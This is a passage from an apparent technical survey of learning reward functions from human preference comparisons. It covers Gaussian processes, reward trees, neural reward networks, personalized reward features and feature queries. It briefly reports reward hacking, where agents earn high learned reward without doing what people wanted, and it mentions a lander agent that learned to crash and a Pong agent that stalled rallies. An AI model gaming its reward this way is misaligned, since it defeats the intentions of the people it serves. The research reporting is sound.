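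The constant θ sets how far that influence reaches. If speed is the only feature and θ = 5, the covariance is 0.95 between speeds 0.6 and 0.7, 0.45 between 0.6 and 1.0, and 0.04 between 0.2 and 1.0.

Comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every reward, so Biyik and colleagues pick an arbitrary point Φ₀ and set its reward to zero. The kernel becomes

k(Φ₁, Φ₂) = exp(−θ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖²) − exp(−θ‖Φ₁ − Φ₀‖² − θ‖Φ₂ − Φ₀‖²).

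If either trajectory is at Φ₀, the two terms cancel. The variance at Φ₀ is therefore zero, exactly as if someone had already told the robot that the reward there is zero.

For the person's choices, they use the *probit* model instead of Bradley–Terry:

P(choose τ_A) = F((R(τ_A) − R(τ_B)) / (√2 s)),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is what would happen if the person judged each reward with a normally distributed error of standard deviation s. The curve is almost the same S shape as the logistic one, and a small s plays the part of a high choice consistency.

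Multiplying these probabilities by the normal distribution over rewards gives a posterior that is no longer normal and has no simple formula. Biyik and colleagues use the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak. To find the peak, they maximise

Σᵢ ln F((f(chosen)ᵢ − f(rejected)ᵢ) / (√2 s)) − ½ fᵀK⁻¹f,

where f lists the rewards of all the trajectories in the queries and K is the table of kernel values between them. The first term pulls chosen trajectories above rejected ones, and the second penalises rewards that are large or that differ sharply between similar trajectories. The curvature at the peak gives the spread of the approximation. A method called expectation propagation would be more accurate but slower.

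Consider again the person who prefers a speed of 0.6 to both 0.2 and 1.0, which left the linear reward with a weight of zero. With θ = 5, the zero point at speed 0.2 and √2 s = 1, those two answers give these estimates:

| Speed | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward | 0 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.49 | −0.05 | −0.003 |

The function peaks close to 0.6 even though nobody suggested a squared term. The person treated speeds of 0.2 and 1.0 alike, but the estimates for these speeds differ slightly, only because the zero point is at 0.2. Biyik and colleagues' claim that fixing this point introduces no assumption is true of the preferences that f can represent, but not quite true of the estimates when there are few answers. A speed of 2.0, which nobody has asked about, scores higher than 1.0 because the estimate drifts back to zero far from the data. The variance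 at 2.0 is still close to its starting value of 1, so a planner can avoid the mistake of preferring 2.0 to 1.0 by taking variance into account instead of using only the estimates.

### Choosing queries without sampling functions

Biyik and colleagues choose queries by information gain, as in the linear case, but the computation is harder. With a linear reward, one sampled w scores every trajectory. With a Gaussian process, the algorithm would have to sample new function values for each pair it considers. They therefore derived a formula that needs only the two estimated rewards, μ_A and μ_B, and the variance g of the difference between the rewards:

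gain ≈ h(F((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2s² + g))) − √(c/(c + g)) · exp(−(μ_A − μ_B)² / (2(c + g))),

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer in bits and c = π ln(2) s². For two trajectories with equal estimated rewards, the first term is 1 bit and the gain depends on g alone. With √2 s = 1, it is 0.04 bits if g is 0.1 and 0.41 bits if g is 2. The rule looks for close contests whose outcome would settle a lot. Two identical trajectories have g = 0 and score zero, so this method avoids the useless query that defeats volume removal.

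(The formula above corrects the published one, whose second term uses a noise variance of s² where the choice model has 2s². As printed, it would assign 0.23 bits to a query about two trajectories whose rewards the algorithm already knew exactly, if those rewards were √2 s apart.)

### Simulated users with linear and curved preferences

Biyik and colleagues tested the method in the driving simulation and in Tosser, a simulation in which a robot hits a falling capsule towards a basket. Tosser has two features, the capsule's horizontal range and its number of flips. The simulated users had random rewards, either linear or quadratic in the features, and answered up to 200 queries. Most randomly generated trajectories are uninteresting, with a car just moving back and forth, for example, so the researchers picked test trajectories spread across the feature space.

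When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted choices better than the linear model, whose results varied widely depending on how well a straight line fit each user's reward. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. Choosing queries actively also beat choosing them at random. Each comparison used only five runs.

These simulations don't compare the Gaussian process with a linear model that includes quadratic terms, which would take less computation. A quadratic function of four features is a weighted sum of 14 terms (the four features, their squares and their six products), so this linear model would have matched the simulated users exactly. The Gaussian process is more useful when the designer doesn't know that a quadratic is enough. Biyik and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by keeping a running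 probability that the true reward is linear and using it to choose queries, but they did not build this.

### Teaching a robot mini-golf

The user study used a task in which a quadratic reward would also have failed. A Fetch robot hit a ball towards eight targets, and ten people each gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot was not given the scores or the targets' locations. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were the two features.

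A linear reward over speed and angle is always highest at the edge of what the robot can do, so it could never be highest at a target in the middle. The queries chosen with it were also worse, because they kept comparing extreme speeds and angles. A linear reward could work with other features, such as the distance to each target, but the designer would need to know where the targets were.

Each person answered 50 queries in shuffled order: 15 for each of three methods and five random ones for testing. The robot then played the best shot according to each method, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9. The table gives averages and standard errors.

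| Method | Accuracy on test queries | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active queries | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process, random queries | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear reward, active queries | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The active Gaussian process was significantly better than both alternatives on both measures, but the accuracy figures are coarse. With five test queries per person, each person's accuracy can only be a multiple of 20%. The ten people gave 50 test answers, so 0.74 means 37 correct predictions and 0.62 means 31, a difference of six answers.

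The ratings are stronger evidence because they measure what the person wanted from the robot and the gap is much larger. They also help to separate the effect of the Gaussian process from that of active queries. With random queries, the Gaussian process predicted no more answers than the linear model did, but its shots averaged 1.7 points higher. Active queries added another 1.8 points. However, the researchers built this task so that a linear reward would fail, and the participants had written down their scores before they started, whereas people comparing car rides have no such list to consult.

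### What the journal version adds

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) reports the same user study and adds a harder simulation with Swimmer, a three-link robot that moves across a plane. Its ten features are joint angles, velocities and motor torques, averaged over time. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process was still behind the linear model after 200 queries, though it continued to improve. Its ability to catch up in the earlier simulations therefore depended on their having only two or four features.

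The paper reports that finding the most informative pair among 1,000 stored trajectories took about 83 seconds per query, so a person who answered 15 queries would spend about 20 minutes waiting. Computing time also grows with the number of answers, because the algorithm has to invert a matrix that gains two rows with each query.

Bıyık and colleagues offer a shortcut for people who only want the best trajectory in a fixed setting. One of the two trajectories in each query is always the current best guess, so the algorithm only has to search for the other, which takes 0.12 seconds. They compared the methods on 50 simulated users per task, measuring how far the reward of the chosen trajectory fell short of the best available. In the driving simulation, the shortcut did best early on, but the full method eventually overtook it, probably because the shortcut neglects regions that look poor but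 occasionally contain the best trajectory. In Swimmer, the shortcut stayed ahead for all 200 queries. The researchers drew the true rewards in this test from a Gaussian process, so all the methods started with the right kind of model.

### Growing a reward tree

A Gaussian process gives no formula to read, and with more than two features it is hard even to plot. Reward trees are flexible functions that people can inspect. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, score each time step by passing it through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the altitude at least 50?". The tests lead to one of several *leaves*, and each leaf has a fixed reward. The reward of a trajectory is the sum

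R(τ) = r₁n₁ + r₂n₂ + … + r_m n_m,

where n_l is the number of time steps spent in leaf l and r_l is that leaf's reward. This is a linear reward model again, but the algorithm learns the features, each of which marks out a box in the space of the designer's measurements. Because the tests apply at every time step, a tree can single out a brief near miss, which a function of summed distances may not notice.

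The computer can't search all possible trees, so the method proceeds in stages. It first ignores the time steps and gives each whole trajectory i a score gᵢ that fits the comparisons. It then sets the reward of each leaf to an average of those scores per time step, weighted by the time each trajectory spent there:

r_l = Σᵢ (gᵢ/Tᵢ) nᵢₗ / Σᵢ nᵢₗ,

where Tᵢ is the trajectory's length. Suppose three flights of ten steps have scores of 10, 5 and 0, and spend 0, 2 and 6 steps below a safe altitude. The low leaf gets (0.5 × 2 + 0 × 6)/8 = 0.125 and the safe leaf gets (1 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 + 0 × 4)/22 = 0.64. The tree then scores the flights 6.4, 5.3 and 3.3, which is the right order with smaller gaps.

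To grow the tree, the algorithm tries splitting every leaf on every feature at every candidate threshold and keeps the best split. Bewley and Lecue choose the split that makes the trajectory scores within each leaf most alike. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) instead choose the split that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted, which is closer to the actual goal. Once no split helps, or the tree has 100 leaves, the algorithm removes splits one at a time and keeps the version with the lowest sum of prediction error and a small penalty per leaf.

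### Trees learned from people

Bewley and Lecue collected comparisons from 62 people on four simulated tasks, with a limit of about 600 answers per task. They then used each learned tree to train an agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error to earn more reward. On two tasks, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole, the agents did nearly as well as those trained on comparisons generated from the true reward.

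The method failed on the other two tasks, and inspecting the trees helped to show why. In one task, a car has to drive to a randomly placed goal. The tree gave its highest reward for being within 1.16 units of the goal, which is sensible, but it also penalised leaving a narrow horizontal band and rewarded some positions facing away from the goal. The car always starts facing right, and in most of the successful runs in the data the goal lay straight ahead, so driving straight appeared good in itself. The leaf formula is prone to this kind of causal confusion because it rewards any state that good trajectories often pass through.

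In another experiment, one person gave feedback while the agent was learning. When the researchers stopped updating the tree after 100 episodes, it rewarded the spacecraft for being near the ground at any speed, and the agent learned to crash. When they spread the same number of answers over more of the training, the resulting tree rewarded slow descent and penalised fast descent, and the landings became softer.

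### Trees against neural networks in simulated jets

Bewley and colleagues (2022) compare trees with neural networks on three tasks for a simulated fast jet: joining another aircraft's flight path, chasing an erratic aircraft, and approaching a runway. Engineers chose 30 features, such as distance, altitude and roll. No pilots took part, and a hand-written reward for each task generated 1,000 error-free comparisons among 200 trajectories. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) present the same results to an aviation audience in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, so the two papers amount to one study.

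The table gives the median regret over ten repeats. A regret of 0 means the agent flew as well as one that planned with the true reward, and 1 means it flew as badly as one using random controls.

| Task | Neural network | Tree, split on wrong predictions | Tree, split on score variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

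The newer trees, with only about 20 leaves, came close to the networks. On Follow and Land, they correctly predicted the direction of more comparisons than the networks did, but the resulting flying was worse. One likely reason is that every state in a leaf has the same reward, so a planner gets no extra reward for small improvements until it crosses a threshold.

That would also fit the large gap on Follow, where the true reward changes steadily with distance and a tree can only approximate the slope with steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees do relatively better as the true reward becomes more nonlinear, but acknowledge that three tasks can't establish this. The Follow reward is a weighted sum of three of the 30 features, so a linear model could have represented it exactly and would have been just as readable, but the study doesn't include one.

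Trees were about as robust to poor data as networks. Performance held up until roughly 20% of the answers were wrong, and it fell only slightly with 250 comparisons instead of 1,000.

### Reading a tree

Bewley and colleagues examined the best of their ten Chase trees, which had 17 leaves. The true reward heavily penalises flying below an altitude of 50, and the tree contained exactly that threshold. Only 8 of 500 test flights went below that altitude. The true reward also favours staying 20 units from the other aircraft, but the tree's lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so it had not learned the ideal distance. The tree also used several features that the true reward does not use.

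An engineer can trace each number to its source. The low-altitude leaf contained 30 time steps from four flights. In 49 comparisons, one flight had visited this leaf and the other had visited its neighbour above the threshold, and the safer flight won every time. Another leaf gave a high reward to a state far from the target based on a single time step, taken from a flight that was good for other reasons. Someone checking the tree could spot that leaf and delete it or ask for more comparisons. The tree can also be used to write an explanation for a trainee pilot, listing when the flight gained or lost reward and which test was responsible. The researchers did not measure whether pilots or engineers would find such explanations useful.

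### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, apply Gaussian process rewards to assistive robots such as exoskeletons. The features are a setting's effects on the wearer, such as the energy spent on walking, and are unknown until the wearer tries it. Their method learns one function that predicts these effects and another that gives their reward, and it chooses each trial to improve both. To speed up the computation, it approximates the Gaussian process with a weighted sum of many randomly chosen wave-shaped functions, so the model is again linear, but in those functions. In simulation, the method needed fewer trials than an information-gain rule based only on the reward. The 30 simulated users had rewards drawn from Gaussian processes, and no real users have tested the method.

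*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a way to use active querying with neural networks despite their many parameters. After training a network on some initial answers, the algorithm finds the few directions in which the network's parameters changed most and tracks uncertainty only along those. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a readable reward model that computes a written response's score from qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. People label these qualities only where a label would be most informative.

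### When to choose this option

A flexible function over chosen features makes sense when the designer is confident about which features matter but unsure how they combine. With two to four features and at most a couple of hundred answers, a Gaussian process is the better supported choice, and it also shows where its estimates are unreliable. A tree is more practical when there are dozens of candidate features and several hundred answers, and someone needs to check the result. If the designer can guess the form of the nonlinearity, adding a squared term or a product of features to a linear reward is simpler than either and needs fewer answers.

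Neither method can recover a feature that the designer left out, such as jerkiness. A more flexible reward function can even hide the omission by fitting a listed feature that happened to vary with jerkiness in the queries, as the car's tree did with driving straight ahead.

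## Learning all the features with a neural network

A designer who doesn't know which features matter can have a neural network learn all of them. The network takes in a state, or raw observations such as the pixels of a video frame, and outputs a reward. The designer doesn't write any feature formulas, so the reward can depend on anything that can be inferred from the inputs, including things the designer would have forgotten. But the network now has to learn both the features and the weights from people's choices between trajectories.

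### The last layer is still a weighted sum

Training uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as before, but it now adjusts all the network's parameters instead of only a list of weights.

The final layer of such a network usually multiplies the values from the layer before it by weights and adds them up:

r(x) = w·φ(x) + b.

Here φ(x) is the list of values in the last hidden layer. The constant b cancels when the two trajectories have the same length. This is the linear reward model, except that training also changes φ.

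A neural network can represent the preferences of the person who prefers a speed of 0.6 to both 0.2 and 1.0. With speed as the only feature, the linear model's fitted weight was zero. Suppose a network has two hidden units that compute max(0, v) and max(0, v − 0.6), and the last layer gives them weights of 1 and −2. The rewards at speeds 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 are then 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The constant 0.6 in the second hidden unit sets the preferred speed, and training can adjust it to fit the person's answers. In a linear model, that constant would be part of a feature's formula, which is fixed before training.

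This freedom makes the last-layer weights hard to interpret. For example, the reward w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ can also be written as w₁(φ₁ + φ₂) + (w₂ − w₁)φ₂. The weight on φ₂ can be positive in one version and negative in the other, even though both networks make the same predictions.

### Learning from clips of robots and video games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that learning all the features with a neural network could work on tasks much more complex than those in earlier preference studies. The method runs three processes at once. An agent learns by trial and error to earn more of the current estimated reward, people compare pairs of short clips of its behaviour, and the algorithm refits the reward network to all the comparisons so far.

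The clips lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. They could choose one clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. For most tasks, the people were contractors who had read only a one- or two-sentence description of the goal.

| Task | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Close to an agent trained on the true reward |
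| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but often below an agent trained on the game score |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | about 1,300 | Level for much of the time, but confused by changes in the background |

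The last three tasks had no existing reward function, and the researchers answered the comparisons themselves. Answering those for the backflip took them less than an hour. The backflip is the best argument for the method, because a person can easily recognise a good one but would struggle to write a reward function for it.

The robotics results are weaker evidence for learning the features than the Atari results. According to Christiano and colleagues, the true reward in each robotics task was at most a quadratic function of quantities such as position and velocity. A designer who knew this could have used a linear model with squared terms and products, and might have needed far fewer answers. In the Atari games, the network had to work from the observations with no hand-made features.

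Christiano and colleagues changed the standard Bradley–Terry model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The probability of choosing the first clip is then 0.05 + 0.9σ(difference in reward), which stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so the loss from one answer is at most ln 20, or about 3. Without this change, a careless answer to an obvious question can produce a very large loss and push the network to fit that answer.

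Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks and showed people the pairs of clips on which the networks' predictions varied most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Disagreement among a few networks is a crude measure of uncertainty, and they suggest that estimating the value of each answer, as the linear methods do, would be better.

The timing of the questions mattered more. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent later reached situations that no comparison had covered, and the reward network was often wrong about them. In Pong, such an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on and on. Katz and colleagues' driving networks also learned from a fixed set of answers, so they could have the same problem.

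The same group soon added demonstrations. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games. The agents beat an imitation-learning baseline on seven and reached superhuman scores on two. The team also reported *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high learned reward without doing what people wanted. Developers of large language models later adopted the same basic method, but had people choose between written responses instead of clips.

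### How much the answers have to supply

With "equally good" as a third answer, 700 answers contain less than 140 bytes of information, and the network has to learn both the features and the weights from them.

With fixed features, telling apart 1,000 settings of the weights takes at least ten answers. If there are also 1,000 possible feature lists, it takes at least 20. But a network can represent far more than 1,000 feature lists. If 100 of its parameters each had ten meaningfully different values, telling these combinations apart would take at least 333 answers.

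In practice, networks can learn from fewer answers than they have parameters. The driving networks, for example, had 601 parameters and learned from 70 answers. Many parameter settings give almost the same reward, and training tends to find fairly smooth functions. These tendencies determine the reward wherever the answers don't, so if they don't suit the task, the network will be wrong in regions the questions didn't cover.

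Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. That is cheap for teaching an agent one task, but the method is much less practical if every car buyer has to answer thousands of questions before the car drives the way they like.

### Finding the direction that matters

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse mathematically how a reward network finds a feature. They assume that each input x is a list of d numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and that the true reward is

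r(x) = s(u·x).

The true reward depends on only one weighted sum of the inputs. The network is not given the direction u or the curve s, which is a polynomial with a maximum value. For each input, it receives the true reward plus bounded noise.

The algorithm first holds the last layer fixed and learns the direction of each hidden unit's weight vector. It then freezes the hidden units and fits the last layer by linear regression on the learned features.

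Each hidden unit starts out pointing in a random direction, so its overlap with u is only about 1/√d, or 0.1 for 100 inputs. If the reward tends to rise or fall along u, even this small overlap is enough for training to push the unit in a useful direction. Without such a trend, the push is much weaker. How weak depends on the *information exponent* of the curve of reward along u, which is the degree k of the first polynomial in the standard series z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, … that correlates with the curve. A standard method needs roughly d^(k−1) samples to find u, or d if k is 1.

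For example, the curve s(z) = −z⁴ + 6z² − 3 has two equal peaks and an information exponent of 4. With 100 inputs, the formula gives about 100³ (a million) samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But the square of this curve correlates with z² − 1, so the square has an exponent of 2. A network that could learn from squared rewards would need about 100 samples by the same formula.

Weighting the samples by their rewards has this effect. If a sample with label y has weight exp(y/T), where T is called the *temperature*, the signal that trains the hidden units is

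y exp(y/T) = y + y²/T + y³/(2T²) + …

The second term contains the squared reward. Higuchi and colleagues prove that, for any fixed temperature T above a certain threshold, a constant fraction of the hidden units learn u with high probability. The number of samples needed then depends on the lowest exponent that any transformation of the labels could achieve. The threshold doesn't grow with d, whereas an earlier analysis required a temperature that did. The guarantee doesn't cover very low temperatures because, they explain, training would then concentrate on a few high-reward samples, which may be misleading before the network has learned the right feature.

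They also study what happens when a policy uses the learned reward. The policy starts from a reference behaviour and multiplies the probability of each option by exp(estimated reward/T), where the temperature T can differ from the one used in training. Lower temperatures concentrate the policy on options with high estimated rewards. A small average error under the reference behaviour is therefore not enough, because the policy may mostly choose options with larger errors.

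Lowering the temperature can raise the bound on the loss in true reward. For a curve with an ordinary rounded peak, halving the temperature multiplies the part of the bound due to limited data by about 2.6. That part shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so cancelling the increase would take about 45 times as many samples. Another factor in the bound, which measures how well the training data covers the policy's behaviour, can also get worse. The bound is an upper limit, and the actual loss may be much smaller. Even so, it seems better to learn the features at a moderate temperature and then lower it only as far as the data allows.

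A designer can't use the theorems to work out how many comparisons to collect. Real inputs are rarely independent and normally distributed, people's preferences usually depend on more than one direction, and the learner in this analysis receives numerical rewards, which contain more information than choices. The proofs also assume that the policy optimises the estimated reward perfectly, and the bounds on its performance exclude extreme inputs. The analysis does show why learning the features can require most of the data. Training must first align the hidden units with the right direction in a d-dimensional input space, and then only has to fit the last layer.

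### Shared features with personal weights

Many people can share the cost of finding the features. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give person h the reward

r_h(x) = w_h·φ(x).

Everyone has the same φ, a large neural network, but each person has their own short list of weights. The algorithm first trains φ on comparisons from many people, called raters, and fits each rater's weights at the same time. For a new person, it freezes φ and fits only w_h, which is ordinary logistic regression with a convex loss. (The published loss takes the logarithm of the weighted feature difference itself, which is undefined when the difference is negative. The logistic function is evidently missing.)

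The training data must record which answers came from the same rater, but it doesn't need the raters' names. Suppose half the raters like long responses from a chatbot and the other half like short ones. If the algorithm pools their answers, length doesn't predict which response wins, so a length feature wouldn't improve the network's predictions. If each rater has separate weights, length predicts every rater's choices, with a positive weight for some and a negative weight for others.

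Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the average loss on the training data can be from the average loss over the whole population. With m raters and n answers from each, and the loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound for a fixed model is

(1/3m) [g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))],

where A is the average variance of the loss within a person's answers, B is the variance between people's average losses, and g is 3.7 for 95% confidence. Suppose A is 0.04 and B is 0.01. Collecting 600 answers as ten from each of 60 people gives a bound of 0.067, and unlimited answers from the same 60 people would only lower it to 0.061. One answer from each of 600 people gives 0.027. Recruiting more people therefore helps more than asking the same people more questions. But one answer can't determine a person's weights, so in practice each rater has to answer several questions.

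### Tests on simulated users

The main experiments used pairs of chatbot responses from a public dataset, with about 61,000 pairs for training and 985 for testing. Simulated users judged the responses on 13 properties, such as length, share of adjectives and how many words also appeared in the prompt. Each user either liked or disliked each property and always chose accordingly. The model learned 32 features from the choices of 60 simulated raters, without being given the 13 properties, and Barreto and colleagues then tested it on 500 new users.

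| Method | Answers from each new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | none | 62.6% |
| Pooled features, personal weights | 10 | 62.9% |
| Shared features, personal weights | 10 | 70.5% |
| Three-layer feature network, also retrained on new users' answers | 10 | 55.4% |
| The same network | 100 | 57.1% |

The pooled features came from a network trained on answers that weren't labeled by person. Fitting personal weights to these features barely helped, which suggests the network had lost the information that distinguishes people's preferences. Retraining part of the feature network on new users' answers did worse than using one reward for everyone, probably because there were too many parameters to fit with so little data.

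Barreto and colleagues also gave ten of a user's choices to two large language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and asked them to predict the next one. Both did about as well as chance. In a separate test with a user who cared only about helpfulness, Gemini got 63% right with no examples and 62% with ten. The models seem to have applied a standard they already had for good responses instead of learning from the examples, though newer models may do better.

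The accuracy of the shared-feature model depended heavily on the number of answers:

| Answers from the new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 79.0% |

The personal model was less accurate than the single reward for everyone when it had five answers or fewer. A system that starts with the average reward and moves towards a personal one as answers arrive would probably avoid this problem. The later gains were small. There are only 8,192 possible users, so 13 noiseless answers could in principle identify one of them, yet the model was still wrong about a fifth of the time after 90 answers. The learned features may therefore be the main limit on accuracy, although the researchers also fitted each user's weights with only a few hundred small updates.

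To get closer to real preferences, Barreto and colleagues replaced the simulated users with existing reward models, each trained on choices by real people. They kept only the pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority. They learned the shared features from all but one of the reward models, then used 50 answers from the remaining one to determine its weights. In most cases, this matched or significantly beat both the single reward and the pooled features. But each reward model represents the average preferences of many people, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would fit an individual.

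Two other groups proposed nearly the same design at about the same time. According to Barreto and colleagues, the group led by Shenfeld also ran a small experiment with human users and used active querying to choose each new user's questions.

Once a system has a new person's weights, it still has to use them to change its behaviour. Barreto and colleagues tried the simplest way, generating several responses and picking the one with the highest personal reward. As the number of candidates grew, up to 40, users more often preferred this response to the one picked using the single reward. Other methods train one policy that accepts any set of weights, so a new user's preferences can take effect without further training.

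### Choosing questions when the features are fixed

When the features are frozen, the linear case's methods for choosing queries apply again, since they don't depend on where the features came from. *Asking Smarter Questions*, for example, allows hand-coded features, learned features and features that a language model extracts from a description of the task.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) uses this approach to learn a person's taste in generated images. The person picks the best of several images. The features come from CLIP, a network already trained to match images with text, so only the weights have to be learned from these choices.

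The method plans the questions before the person has answered any. With two images per question, each answer contributes a table of numbers called its *Fisher information*,

p(1 − p)ψψᵀ,

where p is the probability of choosing the first image and ψ is the feature difference. Schacht and colleagues prove that the expected error in the weights is at most a constant times the inverse of the total table, plus a small term for regularisation. If there are two features and all ten questions have ψ = (1, 0), the total says nothing about the second weight. Five questions with (1, 0) and five with (0, 1) provide equal information about both.

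The true p depends on the weights, which are still unknown, so the method assumes that every option is equally likely. This makes planning possible, but it can overrate how informative extreme pairs are. Suppose one pair has a true reward difference of 2, and another has a feature difference in the same direction but three times as large. The method treats the second pair as nine times as informative as the first. It is actually only about a fifth as informative, because almost everyone with those weights would give the same answer.

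Images are generated from written prompts, and there are too many possible prompts to compare them all. Schacht and colleagues instead choose how often each word should appear at each position in the prompt. For a fixed vocabulary, every local optimum of the resulting problem is also a global optimum. They report that the method needed fewer questions than random selection, but the answers came from artificial reward functions and a language model, not from human users.

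### People whose preferences lie outside the shared features

A new person's weights can represent only preferences that depend on the shared features. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes any finite feature list as a truncation of an infinite series of functions that could together represent every reward. The functions left out of the list depend on who supplied the training data.

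Suppose the raters for a self-driving car like either fast, jerky rides or slow, smooth ones. Their weights on speed and smoothness are (1, −1), (2, −2) and (−1, 1). A single learned feature, speed minus smoothness, can explain all their choices, so the network doesn't have to learn the two separately. Now suppose a new passenger likes rides that are both fast and smooth, with weights of (1, 1). If speed and smoothness vary independently and by similar amounts in the queries, the learned feature doesn't predict this passenger's choices. Collecting more answers from the passenger doesn't help, because the fitted weight approaches zero, as in the earlier speed example.

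This problem doesn't affect everyone with unusual preferences, because negative weights can represent someone who likes the opposite of what every rater likes. Some related methods don't allow this. According to Barreto and colleagues, LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so each person must be a mixture of the learned basic reward functions. Another method represents each person by an ideal point that must lie between a set of prototypes, and its developers acknowledge that it can't fit people who fall outside them.

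The main experiments of Barreto and colleagues don't test this problem, because the 500 new users cared about the same 13 properties as the raters, and 60 randomly generated raters would almost certainly differ in enough ways to reveal all 13. In another experiment, the raters were either more varied or less varied than the new users. The single reward lost much more accuracy than the shared features did, but the raters and new users again cared about the same properties.

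The earlier checks of accuracy and consistency can help a designer find such people, who probably need another feature. Barreto and colleagues note that it is easy to add a hand-coded feature to the shared ones. The system could also learn an extra feature from each such person's answers, as Katz and colleagues did for each driver, or retrain the shared features with more varied raters. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* similarly argues that robots should use known features where they fit but not be limited to them when a person's input matches none.

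## Asking people about features as well as choices

Someone who picks the slower of two cars may dislike speed, want more room around the car, or like the lane it was in. The choice alone doesn't reveal the reason, so the methods described so far have to infer it from many choices. The person often knows the reason, though, and researchers have tried several ways of asking for it.

### Naming the feature behind a choice

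Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, add a *feature query* to each comparison. After choosing a trajectory, the person picks the feature that was most responsible for the choice from the robot's list. The probability of naming feature f is

P(f) = exp(γ|w_f ψ_f|) / Σᵢ exp(γ|wᵢ ψᵢ|),

where ψ_f is the difference in that feature between the two trajectories. The constant γ does for feature answers what the choice consistency β does for choices. A feature is a likely answer if it has a large weight and the trajectories differ a lot on it. (The main published formula omits the absolute value around the weight, which would make a strongly disliked feature the least likely answer. A later formula in the paper includes it.)

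Feature queries help most when the choice is obvious. In the speed and clearance example, suppose one trajectory is better by 0.5 on speed and by 0.6 on clearance. Anyone with non-negative weights should prefer it, so the choice reveals almost nothing about their weights. The table shows how the probabilities of the three candidate weights change if β and γ are both 5.

| Candidate (speed, clearance) | Before | After the choice | After the person also names clearance |
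|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0) | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| B (0.6, 0.8) | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| C (0, 1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

If the two features conflict, the feature query adds much less information. A person who picks the slower car with more room must have put clearance ahead of speed, so naming clearance repeats what the choice revealed. The model still counts that answer as new evidence, because Basu and colleagues assume the two answers are independent once the weights are known. If someone chooses the wrong trajectory by mistake and then names a feature that justifies it, the model counts the mistake twice. Basu and colleagues mention the alternative of accepting only features that favour the chosen trajectory.

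They tested the method on driving with seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and a preference for the right-hand lane. A choice among seven features can give up to 2.8 bits of information, compared with one bit for the comparison itself. In simulations with 20 different true rewards, adding feature queries brought the learned weights closer to the true ones for the same number of comparisons, even when the simulated users made mistakes.

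In a pilot study with a few real users, people unexpectedly chose more consistently when they also answered feature queries. Their estimated choice consistency was 5.65 with feature queries and 1.6 without. For a reward difference of 0.5, that means picking the better trajectory 94% of the time instead of 69%. Thinking about features may have helped people compare trajectories, but the questions also differed. With feature queries, the algorithm favoured pairs that differed on only a few features, which are probably easier to judge.

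In the main user study, ten students with driving experience answered 20 queries of each type. They then watched how the car trained by each method drove in ten new situations, and in 74% of the comparisons they chose the one that had learned from feature queries. Both methods used the same number of queries, but each feature query contained two questions. The study therefore doesn't show whether the 20 added feature questions helped more than 20 extra comparisons would have.

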